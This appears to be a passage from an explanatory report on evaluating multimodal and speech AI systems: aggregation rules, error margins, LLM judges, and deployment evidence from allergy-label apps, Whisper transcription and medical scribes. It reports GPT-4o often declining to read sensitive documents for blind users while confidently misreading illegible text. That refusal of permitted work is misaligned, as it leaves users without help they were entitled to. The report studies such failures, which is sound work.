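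A test that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. Someone with an allergy benefits from a model making fewer false statements, whether the improvement comes from better vision or from safety training. But a higher TruthfulQA score after a model has grown larger is poor evidence that the developer worked separately on honesty. The negative result for sycophancy matters more here, because averaging it with the other results would have hidden it. That result comes from text-only models released by mid-2024, so it may not describe current multimodal ones.

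### Why a model generalises better can matter

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 image classifiers on nine qualities and found that most of the qualities improved together. More accurate classifiers generalised better to sketches, silhouettes and other unfamiliar styles, and their accuracy varied less between classes of object (class balance). Calibration was mostly unrelated to the other qualities. The paper is inconsistent about whether it was related to accuracy. It reports in one place that more accurate models were significantly better calibrated, and in another that calibration was significantly related only to generalisation, class balance and a preference for shape over texture.

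The researchers also compared matched groups of models that differed mainly in one respect. In this table, generalisation is the ratio of accuracy on five unfamiliar image sets to ordinary accuracy. Lower calibration error is better.

| Change to the models | Models per group | Generalisation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers trained on a larger labelled dataset | 16 | 0.61 → 0.69 | 0.0046 → 0.0027 |
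| Pre-training without labels, then fine-tuning | 25 | 0.58 → 0.73 | 0.0034 → 0.0045 |
| Vision-language models instead of standard ones | 24 | 0.56 → 1.00 | 0.0044 → 0.0337 |
| A modern training recipe run for 600 passes | 19 | 0.52 → 0.31 | 0.0044 → 0.0030 |

More labelled data improved both generalisation and calibration. Moving to vision-language models, which match images to text as CLIP does, greatly improved generalisation but made calibration error nearly eight times as large. The modern training recipe worsened generalisation and improved calibration, although the improvement in calibration could be due to chance, as could the slightly worse calibration in the second row. Whether generalisation and calibration improve together therefore seems to depend on what the developer changed.

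The vision-language models were less accurate on ordinary images (74% against 81%), which makes their ratio look better, but they were also clearly more accurate on the unfamiliar images. They were larger, had been trained on far more data, and picked labels without training on the main test's categories, which complicates the comparison. Hesse and colleagues measured calibration on ordinary images, so the results don't show how confident the models were about the sketches.

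This study also shows that small samples can mislead. Earlier researchers had reported that classifiers resistant to deliberate attacks generalise better too. Hesse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between attack resistance and generalisation in a smaller set of models similar to the earlier researchers' set, but no significant correlation across all 326 models. The relationship was negative for convolutional networks and positive for transformers, two common designs. A correlation from 30 assistants could be just as sensitive to which models were included.

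### Controlling for capability

One way to separate generalisation from capability is to compare models with the same ordinary accuracy. For example, Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B tied on clean images in the corruption tests described earlier, so an evaluator could check whether the one that kept more accuracy on enlarged images was also more honest about missing images. A single pair is weak evidence, so the evaluator needs many pairs, chosen before seeing the honesty results. The test also needs enough questions to show that the models are matched, because models can appear tied by chance. With 1,000 questions, an accuracy of 84% has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

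Partial correlation uses all the models instead of only the matched ones. It estimates how closely generalisation g and trustworthiness t are related once capability c has been taken into account:

r(g, t given c) = [r(g, t) − r(g, c) × r(t, c)] / √{[1 − r(g, c)²] × [1 − r(t, c)²]}

Suppose generalisation and trustworthiness each have a correlation of 0.8 with capability, and 0.64 with each other. The numerator of their partial correlation, controlling for capability, is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0, so capability accounts for the whole relationship, even though 0.64 is a high correlation.

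The method is only as reliable as its measure of capability. If a fifth of the variance in the capability scores is noise, the two correlations with capability drop from 0.8 to about 0.72, and the partial correlation rises from 0 to about 0.26. An evaluator could mistake that for a real link between generalisation and trustworthiness. Combining several capability tests, as Ren and colleagues did, reduces the noise. The trustworthiness score must also leave out accuracy under shift, for the reason given earlier.

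### Testing a claim about visual grounding

In *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization...* (March 2026), Rahman, Rahman and colleagues claimed to have found a link that remains after these controls. They asked eight models to explain their reasoning step by step while answering questions about videos or following instructions in buildings and kitchens. Software then checked what the models said they saw against the images. The step grounding rate, which is close to honesty as defined here, is the average share of these claims that the images support. It correlated at 0.83 with how well the models kept their performance on new objects, houses and recipes.

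The rate seems to measure the models' use of the images. Altering the images lowered it by 18.2 points, while rewording the question lowered it by only 3.1, though accuracy fell by about 8 points in both cases. Random but grammatical reasoning scored about 18%, compared with 48% to 72% for the models on the video questions.

The statistical evidence for the correlation is weak. Its 24 points come from testing the same eight models on three benchmarks, and a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others, so the points are not independent. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.91, which is narrower than the 0.64 to 0.92 that the standard formula gives for 24 independent points. For eight points, the formula gives 0.30 to 0.97. Eight models are enough to suggest a positive relationship, but too few to show how strong it is.

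Accuracy explains the results almost as well. On STAR, the benchmark of video questions, the published figures give these correlations across the eight models:

| Properties compared on STAR | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and grounding | 0.99 |
| Grounding and the drop under shift | −0.99 |
| Accuracy and the drop under shift | −0.98 |

Rahman and colleagues report 0.81 for grounding on STAR, so they may have measured the loss differently. They also report a partial correlation of 0.68 after controlling for accuracy. The STAR figures give a stronger one, about −0.79 with the drop. But accuracy and grounding are so closely related that the models' grounding rates differ by less than one point on average after controlling for accuracy. Switching to a different checking program changed the rates by as much as 8%, so the method may be too imprecise to measure the differences that the partial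 correlation depends on.

The paper's matched-pair claim, which is easier to check, is that whenever two models were within one point of each other in accuracy, the better-grounded one lost less accuracy under shift. Video-LLaVA and InternVL2-7B are a counterexample on all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Grounding | Drop under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | Video-LLaVA | 71.4% | 62.1% | 8.6 points |
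| | InternVL2-7B | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8.9 points |
| R2R | Video-LLaVA | 62.7% | 58.4% | 8.6 points |
| | InternVL2-7B | 63.4% | 59.7% | 9.1 points |
| TEACh | Video-LLaVA | 52.8% | 54.6% | 7.2 points |
| | InternVL2-7B | 53.6% | 55.9% | 7.5 points |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so they don't show that grounding is harmful. Other pairs support the claim, such as LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL2-7B on R2R. Grounding may well help models generalise, but a convincing test would need many more models, including some that are accurate but poorly grounded.

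### Comparing versions of the same model

Successive versions of a model usually have the same developer and similar training methods, so comparing them involves fewer confounding differences than comparing 30 unrelated models. In MultiTrust-X, the trustworthiness score rose from 51.1 for Qwen-VL-Chat to 63.3 for Qwen2-VL-Chat, and from 72.8 for Claude 3 Sonnet to 76.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it fell from 78.3 for GPT-4V to 76.6 for GPT-4o.

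Results for the more recent pairs in the developers' honesty tests are also mixed. GPT-5 did much better than o3 on missing charts, but Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview on missing references. Neither comparison included a matching test of generalisation, so the results show only that a newer, more capable version can be either more or less honest than the earlier one.

A new version of a model usually changes several things at once, including its safety training. Researchers who can retrain a model have more control over what changes. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on safety examples rewritten as step-by-step reasoning and gave it an image encoder trained to resist attacks. Its trustworthiness score rose from 48.5 to 69.7, close to the average for the proprietary models, without a larger language model. Because they changed both the data and the encoder, we can't tell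 from the overall score how much each contributed.

Most evaluators can't retrain a commercial model, but they can run the old and new versions on the same photographs. Suppose an update to model A raises its accuracy on poorly lit labels from 66% to 74%, but also makes it answer questions about missing photographs 55% of the time instead of 45%. The new version generalises better but is less honest. If one photograph in five is poorly lit and one in fifty is missing, the update would produce about 16 more correct answers on poorly lit labels per 1,000 requests, and two more answers about missing photographs. Whether the app should adopt it depends on how likely those two answers are to tell someone with an allergy that the food is safe.

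## Combining the measurements into a profile or a score

The developer of the allergy app has to choose one model, even if each is better at something. The table below shows four invented results for A and B, each from 1,000 questions. The agreement figures come from a new set of labels, and the other three results come from the earlier tests.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clear photographs | 0.84 | 0.78 |
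| Accuracy in poor lighting | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Same answer to typed label and photograph | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Says so when the photograph is missing | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Arithmetic mean of the four | 0.750 | 0.740 |
| Geometric mean | 0.734 | 0.738 |
| Minimum | 0.55 | 0.68 |

Model A ranks higher under the arithmetic mean, and model B ranks higher under the other two rules. The models are the same in all three rows, so which one looks better depends on the rule.

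### What each rule rewards

A profile reports the four results separately and lets readers decide how much each one matters. This is useful when readers have different needs, as a shop sorting its stock and a person with an allergy do. Neither A nor B does at least as well as the other on every measure, so the profile alone doesn't settle which to choose. Readers who need a decision will combine the results in their heads, using a rule that nobody else can check.

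A weighted mean makes the rule for combining the measurements explicit. Its weights have a clear meaning when they are shares of requests. If 78% of the app's requests come with a clear photograph, 20% with a poorly lit one and 2% with none, A responds properly to 79.8% of requests and B to 75.8%. Agreement isn't a kind of request, so its weight has to come from a judgement about how much it matters.

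*Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) accepts plain averaging across datasets that measure the same property. For different properties, it proposes sampling preferences instead, because a plain average doesn't reflect users' priorities. A simple version for A and B draws the four weights at random, with every combination equally likely. A leads for 59% of the combinations and B for 41%, so A's lead depends heavily on the weights. B overtakes A once honesty about missing photographs gets about 30% of the weight, if the other three share the rest equally.

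The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how efficiently organisations use AI, points out that a high score can fully offset a low one in an arithmetic mean but not in a geometric one. For example, a model that declined every request would score 0 on both accuracy tests and 1 on both agreement and honesty. Its arithmetic mean would be 0.5, but its geometric mean would be 0.

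*Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) notes that the geometric mean works as a veto only when a score is exactly 0. A model with three scores of 0.95 and one of 0.30 still gets 0.71. The review also ranked ten countries under several aggregation rules. Replacing the arithmetic mean with the minimum moved every country by one or two places, and changing the weights altered the ranking about as much as changing the rule.

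The minimum reflects only the worst result. *Position: Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) defends it for properties that depend on one another, such as factual accuracy and fluency, since fluent writing is of little use if the facts are wrong. The paper treats the minimum as the cautious end of a family of rules that also includes the arithmetic mean, and recommends that evaluators state which rule they use. The choice can change how A and B rank. In a score that blends the arithmetic mean and the minimum, B overtakes A once the minimum makes up about 7% of the blend.

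But the minimum discards every result except the lowest, so A's score would stay at 0.55 even if it read every clear photograph correctly. It also counts A's 55% on missing photographs as a worse weakness than its 66% in poor lighting, although poorly lit photographs are ten times as common in the app.

### Vetoes

A veto rejects any system that exceeds a limit on one kind of failure, however good its other results are. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that any weighted arithmetic mean can rank a system first even though it does worse than another system on a critical property. For example, a system that scores 1 on three equally weighted properties and 0 on the fourth averages 0.75, which beats a system that scores 0.70 on all four. Lonkar proposes applying the vetoes first and using the mean only to rank the systems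 that pass.

Under this rule, a system passes a veto only if the upper confidence limit on its error rate is no higher than the maximum set in advance. On the blurred photographs in the first example, A denied a listed allergen 40 times in 1,000 and B did so 10 times. If the app's developer allows at most 2%, A fails with an observed rate of 4%. B passes because its observed rate is 1% and the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 1.7%. If the developer allowed only 1.5%, B would fail too, even though its observed rate is lower than that.

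A test with no errors at all doesn't show that the risk is zero. If n independent questions produce no errors, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model answers 1,000 questions without an error, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 0.3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 2,995 questions without an error, and more if some of the questions concern the same packet.

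Vetoes have a drawback too, because two almost identical systems can fall on either side of a limit and only one will be accepted. Someone who understands the harm also has to set the limit before the results arrive. Lonkar argues only from theory and doesn't test whether systems chosen this way cause less harm.

### Failures on the same questions

Separate averages don't show whether a model fails on the same questions each time. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in each of three conditions: clear photographs, poorly lit photographs and typed labels. If it misses the same 200 of 1,000 questions each time, it gets 80% right in all three conditions. If it misses a different 200 each time, 600 questions fail somewhere and only 40% succeed throughout. In general, when pₖ is the accuracy in condition k,

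1 − Σₖ (1 − pₖ) ≤ share right in every condition ≤ smallest pₖ

with 0 as the lower limit if the left-hand side is negative.

For each packet, the allergy app should read a clear photograph, read a poorly lit one and say so if the photograph is missing. Based on the averages alone, model A could do all three for between 5% and 55% of packets, and model B for between 16% and 68%. The upper limits equal the models' scores under the minimum rule, so the minimum is the most optimistic estimate of joint success consistent with the averages.

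Evaluators can measure joint success directly only if they test the same items in every condition and keep the individual answers, as REST does for text and images. *Sci-Rho* (2026), a benchmark of science and mathematics problems with images, reports both average-case accuracy and worst-case accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model gets every variant right.

In *MInfoVisQA*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a more gradual measure. They translated 128 English questions, and the charts and tables they refer to, into 23 other languages, giving 24 versions of each. For questions in English and in Chinese, they calculate the share that a model answers correctly with the chart or table in at least k of the 24 languages, for every k from 1 to 24. The order of the models changed as k increased.

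The benchmark also shows that an average can hide large differences between languages. When the question and the chart were in the same language, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Kimi-K3 both averaged about 80.4%, but Gemini's accuracy varied by 7.8 points between its best and worst languages, and Kimi's by 20.3. Most of Kimi's extra variation comes from Telugu, where it scored 64.1% and Gemini scored 77.3%, a difference of 17 questions out of 128. Without Telugu, Kimi's spread would be 8.6 points and its average slightly higher than Gemini's. The two people who checked the translations were native Chinese speakers who relied on translation tools for most other languages, so some Telugu questions may be faulty, though both models received the same ones.

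The share of questions that Kimi answered correctly in all 24 languages is at most 64.1%. This limit matters to a publisher that wants the same chart to be equally usable everywhere, but a reader in Warsaw needs only the Polish score, on which Kimi leads by 82.8% to 78.1%. Joint success is most useful when the same person will encounter all the conditions, as when a shopper photographs a packet in a bright shop and again in a dim kitchen.

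### The Vector Institute's profile

In their September 2026 framework, Raza and colleagues at the Vector Institute in Toronto chose a profile with eight dimensions: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. Evaluators score each test in its own units, then convert the result to a band from 0 to 4. The framework has six conversion rules, and the two for ordinary rates are as follows.

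| Band | Meaning | Rate where higher is better | Rate where lower is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Excellent | 80% or more | Under 5% |
| 3 | Good | 60% to under 80% | 5% to under 10% |
| 2 | Adequate | 40% to under 60% | 10% to under 20% |
| 1 | Below expectations | 20% to under 40% | 20% to under 40% |
| 0 | Unacceptable | Under 20% | 40% or more |

The other rules cover continuous measures such as calibration error, costs relative to a budget, rankings against other systems, and rates that should fall within a target range. By default, for example, a model should refuse between 85% and 95% of unsafe requests. The default range for abstention is 10% to 30%, which makes sense only if the evaluator knows how many of the test's questions a model should decline.

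If an evaluator treats all four results for A and B as rates where higher is better, A gets bands of 4, 3, 4 and 2, and B gets 3, 3, 4 and 3, so both total 13. B's agreement of 0.80 is exactly on a band boundary, so one fewer matching answer in 1,000 would lower its total to 12 and break the tie. Bands also hide the 15-point difference in agreement, since 0.80 and 0.95 both count as excellent. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns that such categories discard much of the information about how the original scores vary.

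The band also depends on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. A's honesty rate of 55% is "adequate" as a success rate. But Raza and colleagues count claims about absent content as failures. If every reply that doesn't mention the missing photograph counts as such a claim, A's failure rate is 45%, which is "unacceptable", and B's is 30%, which is "below expectations". A and B again tie at 11 in total, but this time the profile clearly shows A's weakness.

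The framework has no default weights. Anyone who needs a single number has to declare the weights before scoring, justify them for the intended use and record them with the evidence. A dimension that no test covers gets "N/A" instead of 0, so a missing measurement doesn't look like a failure. For example, calibration can be N/A for a model whose token probabilities are unavailable.

Three vetoes override the bands. If at least 40% of a benchmark's items were in the model's training data, the evaluator discards that benchmark's score. If at least 20% of an agent's actions are unsafe, its safety band is 0. And if a system asks for confirmation before fewer than 80% of its high-impact actions, its oversight band can't exceed 1. An agent that acts unsafely 19% of the time therefore avoids the safety veto, and its result counts as "adequate" in the ordinary table. The last two vetoes apply only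 to systems that take actions, so an evaluator of the allergy app would have to add one for denied allergens.

Raza and colleagues also require evaluators to check whether each test measures what it is meant to, whether scores are stable across runs and raters, whether test items have leaked into training data, and whether the reported confidence intervals are sound. An independent reviewer checks each submission, and another evaluator reruns 2% of them, favouring those close to a veto. If a rerun's score falls outside the reported confidence interval, the evaluators have to resolve the discrepancy.

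Raza and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still lacks empirical validation. Nobody has shown that a system in band 3 causes fewer problems in use than one in band 2. The thresholds are defaults that the researchers expect to revise, and version 1.0 defines some measures that evaluators can't yet run.

### QUBA's single score

Hesse and colleagues chose a single score, QUBA (Quality Understanding Beyond Accuracy), to rank their 326 image classifiers. They rejected a plain average because the nine qualities have very different scales. They also rejected average ranks, because ranks hide the size of the differences and change whenever someone adds a model. QUBA instead measures how far a model is from the average model:

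QUBA = Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

zᵢ = (model's score − average score) / standard deviation

Calibration error and number of parameters count negatively, because lower is better. The default weights are 1 each for accuracy, calibration, class balance and number of parameters, 1/3 for each of the three kinds of robustness, and 1/2 for each of the two measures of whether a model relies on misleading cues. With these weights, a model's size counts three times as much as its generalisation to unfamiliar styles.

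In this table, generalisation is again accuracy on unfamiliar styles divided by ordinary accuracy.

| Model | QUBA rank | QUBA score | Generalisation | Calibration error | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-B/14 | 1 | 1.08 | 0.86 | 0.0039 | 87 million |
| Hiera-B-Plus | 2 | 1.03 | 0.74 | 0.0130 | 69 million |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 3 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.0023 | 88 million |
| CLIP-L/14 | 243 | −0.65 | 1.04 | 0.0110 | 427 million |

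Hiera-B-Plus came second and CLIP-L/14 came 243rd, even though Hiera-B-Plus had a worse calibration error. Hiera-B-Plus made up for it with excellent class balance, higher accuracy and small size. CLIP generalised better than any of the top five models, but its accuracy, calibration and size lowered its rank. The default ranking is a poor guide for a user who cares mainly about unfamiliar images, though Hesse and colleagues let users change the weights. Doubling the weight of one group of qualities at a time left the top five fairly similar, except when the extra weight went to class balance.

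The QUBA ranking also depended little on which of these classifiers formed the reference group. When the researchers recalculated the averages and standard deviations from five random samples of 100 models, the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.97, although this stability doesn't show that the weights are right.

QUBA needs a large reference group. If A and B were the only models, each would be one standard deviation above average on two measures and one below on the other two, so both would score 0 whatever the size of the differences. The OECD handbook warns that extreme results can also have a large effect on scores of this kind. Hesse and colleagues left out the top and bottom 10% of models when calculating the averages and standard deviations, but this doesn't limit the scores of the extreme models themselves. Because the score is relative, a model can be far above average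 and still not be good enough to deploy. The Vector Institute's fixed bands address that problem, although their thresholds need justifying.

### Whether the difference is larger than chance

A different set of 1,000 questions would have given slightly different results. If A and B answered separate random samples of n questions each, the 95% margin on the difference in their accuracy is

1.96 × √[pA(1 − pA)/n + pB(1 − pB)/n]

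where pA and pB are the two accuracies. For clear photographs this is about 3.4 points, so A's lead of 6 points is probably real. The table gives the margins for the other results, also treating the samples as independent.

| | A minus B | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Clear photographs | +6 points | ±3.4 |
| Poor lighting | −2 points | ±4.1 |
| Agreement | +15 points | ±2.8 |
| Honesty about missing photographs | −15 points | ±4.2 |
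| Arithmetic mean | +1.0 points | ±1.8 |
| Geometric mean | −0.5 points | ±2.0 |
| Minimum | −13 points | about ±4 |

Different models lead on the arithmetic and geometric means, but chance could produce either lead. Only the minimum shows a clear difference between A and B. An evaluator who published the two means to three decimal places without margins of error would be reporting a disagreement that may not exist.

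When both models answer the same questions, a paired comparison is more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference on each question and then the margin on the average difference. Suppose both models are right on 740 of the clear photographs, only A on 100, only B on 40 and neither on 120. The margin is

1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

where b and c are the numbers that only A and only B got right. This gives about 2.3 points instead of 3.4. The gain comes from the questions that both models find easy or both find hard, which say nothing about which model is better.

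Related questions, by contrast, widen the margins. Miller found that allowing for several questions about the same passage made the margins about three times as wide on the reading test DROP. They were nearly twice as wide on MGSM, which repeats each mathematics question in several languages. MInfoVisQA has 8,960 combinations of question and language but only 128 underlying questions. For a model that scores 80%, treating every result as independent gives a margin of 0.8 points. If all the versions of a question succeeded or failed together, the margin would be 6.9 points. The true figure is somewhere between the two, and Jiang and colleagues estimate such margins by resampling whole questions with all their translations.

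*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that were true of the label test, the real margin of error on clear photographs would be between 5.7 and 8.6 points, and A's 6-point lead would be in doubt.

Repeated runs reduce the part of the uncertainty that comes from the model's own variation. If V is the variance in difficulty between questions, W the average variance between runs of the same question and K the number of runs, the variance of the average score is

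(V + W/K) / n

In Miller's example, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Running each question four times halves the variance, but further runs can never bring the total reduction above two thirds. Doubling the number of questions also halves the variance and requires half as many answers, although someone has to write and check the new questions. Repeated answers to the same question are related, so they can't be counted as extra questions.

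Miller advises against lowering the temperature setting just to make scores steadier, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and may not work. In a true-or-false version of the same example, a temperature of zero leaves the variance of a single run unchanged and removes any benefit from repeating the run. An evaluator of the allergy app should use the app's own setting and run each question several times.

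### Checking automated judges against people

These margins hold only if the marking is correct. Many of the tests above use a language model as the judge, and a larger test doesn't remove a judge's bias. In MInfoVisQA, software marks exact matches as correct and sends the rest to GPT-6-Astra, which judged more than half of each model's answers in the four-model comparison. When Jiang and colleagues replaced GPT-6-Astra with two other judges, the four models' scores changed by between −2.4 and +1.5 points, but their order stayed the same.

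GPT-6-Astra was both a judge and one of the models under test, but the results don't suggest that it favoured its own answers. Its lead over Gemini was 2.0 points when it was the judge, and 2.2 and 3.1 points with the other two judges. All three judges may still share the same faults. Only human verdicts could establish which judge is right, and the researchers collected none.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people mark a sample that the judge has also marked. The evaluator can then estimate the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good responses it accepts, and its specificity, the share of bad ones it rejects. A standard correction is

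corrected score = (judge's score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the 55% and 70% for honesty about missing photographs came from a judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. The corrected rates are 52.9% for A and 70.6% for B, so the judge's errors had made the models look more alike than they are. The correction also adds uncertainty. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity had been estimated from 100 honest and 100 dishonest responses marked by people, the margin on A's rate would grow from 3.1 to about 5.6 points.

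A judge may also mark one model's responses more accurately than another's. If B often writes vague caveats that the judge mistakes for admissions that the photograph is missing, the judge's specificity might be only 75% on B's responses. B's corrected rate would then be 64.3%, and its lead over A would shrink from 18 points to 11. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises evaluators to report how much the judge's quality differs between the models they compare. To measure that difference for A and B, people would need to mark a sample of each model's responses without knowing which model wrote them.

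## Checking the scores against deployed use

A score from 1,000 test photographs predicts how well the allergy app will work for its users only if the test resembles their use of the app. Small differences in setting can matter a lot. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, compared versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. The standard large-v3 and a version that developers had retrained for Malay performed equally well on a common English test, with 3.5% of words wrong. In a typical language out of 58, however, large-v3 made about 8 errors per 100 characters, while the retrained version made about 105 because it wrote so much extra text.

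### What changes in use

In most tests, the model has already received the image. In an app, uploads sometimes fail, and the model may then describe a picture it never received. Users also photograph creased food packets in dim kitchens, and a blind user may not know whether the ingredients list is in the frame. If the app shrinks each photograph but the evaluator sends full-size files straight to the model, the test measures a different system from the one people use.

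Most of the benchmarks described earlier also have only one question per image, whereas in a conversation a shopper may ask about milk, then nuts, then what "may contain" means. Each reply becomes part of the next input, so an early mistake can affect later answers.

The model can change too, sometimes without notice. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its comparison figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI evaluated at launch.

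Finally, many users can't check a model's answers against an answer key, as an evaluator can. A sighted shopper can reread the label, but a blind shopper or a patient with a scan report often has to trust the answer. Errors can therefore do more harm in use than the measured error rate suggests.

### Blind users and their own photographs

In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. The app described each photograph in one sentence and then answered questions about it. Participants made 551 diary entries and asked 626 questions. The researchers judged 549 of the questions answerable from the photograph.

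About 92% of the descriptions contained no invented detail. The answers were much less reliable, especially when participants wanted the app to read text.

| Response | All answerable questions (549) | Reading text (156) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, or right but incomplete | 63.0% | 41.0% |
| Partly or wholly false | 22.2% | 34.6% |
| Declined | 10.8% | 17.9% |
| Ignored the question or failed to respond | 4.0% | 6.4% |

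The false answers included wrong medicine doses and cooking times. GPT-4o often declined to read sensitive documents but gave confident answers when the text was illegible. Some participants asked about allergens, although the researchers had told them not to rely on the app alone for critical decisions.

The gap between descriptions and answers doesn't show that long conversations cause errors. The questions required finer detail than a one-sentence description gives, and no conversation had more than seven questions.

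Participants rated their trust in the app at 3.76 out of 5 on average. Low ratings usually came from people who had been able to check the app's answers, such as one whose friend saw mould on a cheese after the app had reported none. High ratings and a lack of complaints are therefore weak evidence that answers are right.

The other 77 questions, 12% of the total, give a rough idea of how often a real photograph doesn't contain the answer. If models A and B responded to such photographs as they did to missing ones in the honesty test, B would be the better choice whenever an unsupported answer is more than about twice as bad as a needless refusal. However, the participants were all experienced users of similar apps, and GPT-4o is an old model, so the 12% and the error rates may not hold for other users and systems.

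### Invented passages in Whisper transcripts

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of a speech-to-text system inventing text. The researchers sent 13,140 short recordings to OpenAI's Whisper service in April 2023 and again in May. The speakers were people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and a comparison group without it. The researchers selected recordings where the two transcripts differed and Whisper had written more words than the speaker said, then checked them by hand.

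They confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up illness or a fake web address. Invented text appeared in 1.7% of recordings from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Pauses probably explain part of the difference, since silence or background noise filled 41% of the recordings from speakers with aphasia and 15% of the rest. The true rates may be higher, because the method misses any invention that Whisper repeated word for word.

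When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings through Whisper again in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text, probably because OpenAI had updated Whisper in November. Ordinary variation between runs can't explain such a large fall, because in the spring a recording that failed in one run also failed in the other about 80% of the time, going by the published counts. Five rival companies' services invented nothing on the same 187 recordings, but the researchers had picked those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison doesn't measure how often those services fail on other recordings.

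The problem persists in the downloadable models. Large-v3, which people still download about 4.6 million times a month, produced words for 26 of Zolkepli's 42 silent clips and for 97% of 600 music clips. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 87% on clips without speech and cut it to 27% by adjusting the model's internal features. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) lists commonly invented phrases so that software can find and remove them.

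These rates are far above 1.4% because the clips contain no speech. How often an app's users meet the problem depends on how much silence and noise they record. Zolkepli searched several collections for warning signs, namely long repetitions and words where a speech detector found no speech. These appeared in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of noisy YouTube audio, but in only 0.01% of clips from a collection of clean read speech. Cutting a test set down to the parts with speech removes the inputs that cause the failure. GigaSpeech also draws on YouTube, but its makers had cut the recordings in this way, so its rate was only 0.41%.

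Preventing a model from inventing words can also make it miss real speech, much as honesty training can cause needless refusals. One retrained version wrote words for only 17% of the silent clips, but it recovered 41% of spoken phrases, compared with 70% for large-v3. Zolkepli then trained models on silence together with spoken versions of the commonly invented phrases. The best model wrote words for 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 83% of spoken phrases.

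### Medical systems in service

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of them. They found omissions in 18% of the checked notes and invented information in 11.5%. In 5.3%, an error could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it.

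If the checked notes were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained such an error. Physicians were supposed to correct the drafts, but they made no changes to 14.9% of the 960 notes that had editing data. The checked notes may not be typical, however, because the physicians were volunteers who judged notes from their own consultations, usually from memory a few hours later.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. They told two AI models to refute each suspected error if they reasonably could, and a third model settled disagreements. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one error that survived this check. Some notes of telephone calls recorded a physical examination. Two clinicians reviewed samples of the surviving errors and agreed with 32 out of 33.

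The standard of proof greatly affected how many suspected errors were accepted. On a sample of them, the strict instruction accepted 9.3% and a lenient one 79.0%. We therefore can't tell from the 31.3% in this audit and the 11.5% from Davis which scribes are better. Fox and colleagues also couldn't get a version number for any of the products, so someone who repeats the audit won't know whether the scribes have changed.

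Buyers can also collect good evidence and then give it too little weight. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), 12 of the 20 scribes that the province approved had recorded the wrong drug in a test with two simulated consultations, and nine had invented information. Accuracy counted for 4% of the total score and had no minimum, so a scribe could score zero on it and still pass. Rejecting any scribe that recorded the wrong drug would have prevented this. The vendors also produced their notes offline, so they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result.

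*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and Teague, 2025) evaluates a model that drafts X-ray reports in clinical use. The model screened 97,651 X-ray studies for unexpected pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung. It flagged 72.7% of the clinically significant cases and raised a false alarm on about one in 1,000 of the other studies. Reviewers who checked only the flagged studies would not find the 27% it missed.

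### What medical studies leave untested

*Trustworthiness Evaluation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 34 peer-reviewed studies, published between January 2022 and March 2026, of models that interpret medical images.

| Property | Studies that tested it |
|---|---|
| Robustness | 14 (41.2%) |
| Hallucination | 9 (26.5%) |
| Distribution shift | 6 (17.6%) |
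| Visual grounding | 5 (14.7%) |
| Interpretability | 4 (11.8%) |
| Fairness | 4 (11.8%) |
| Calibration | 2 (5.9%) |
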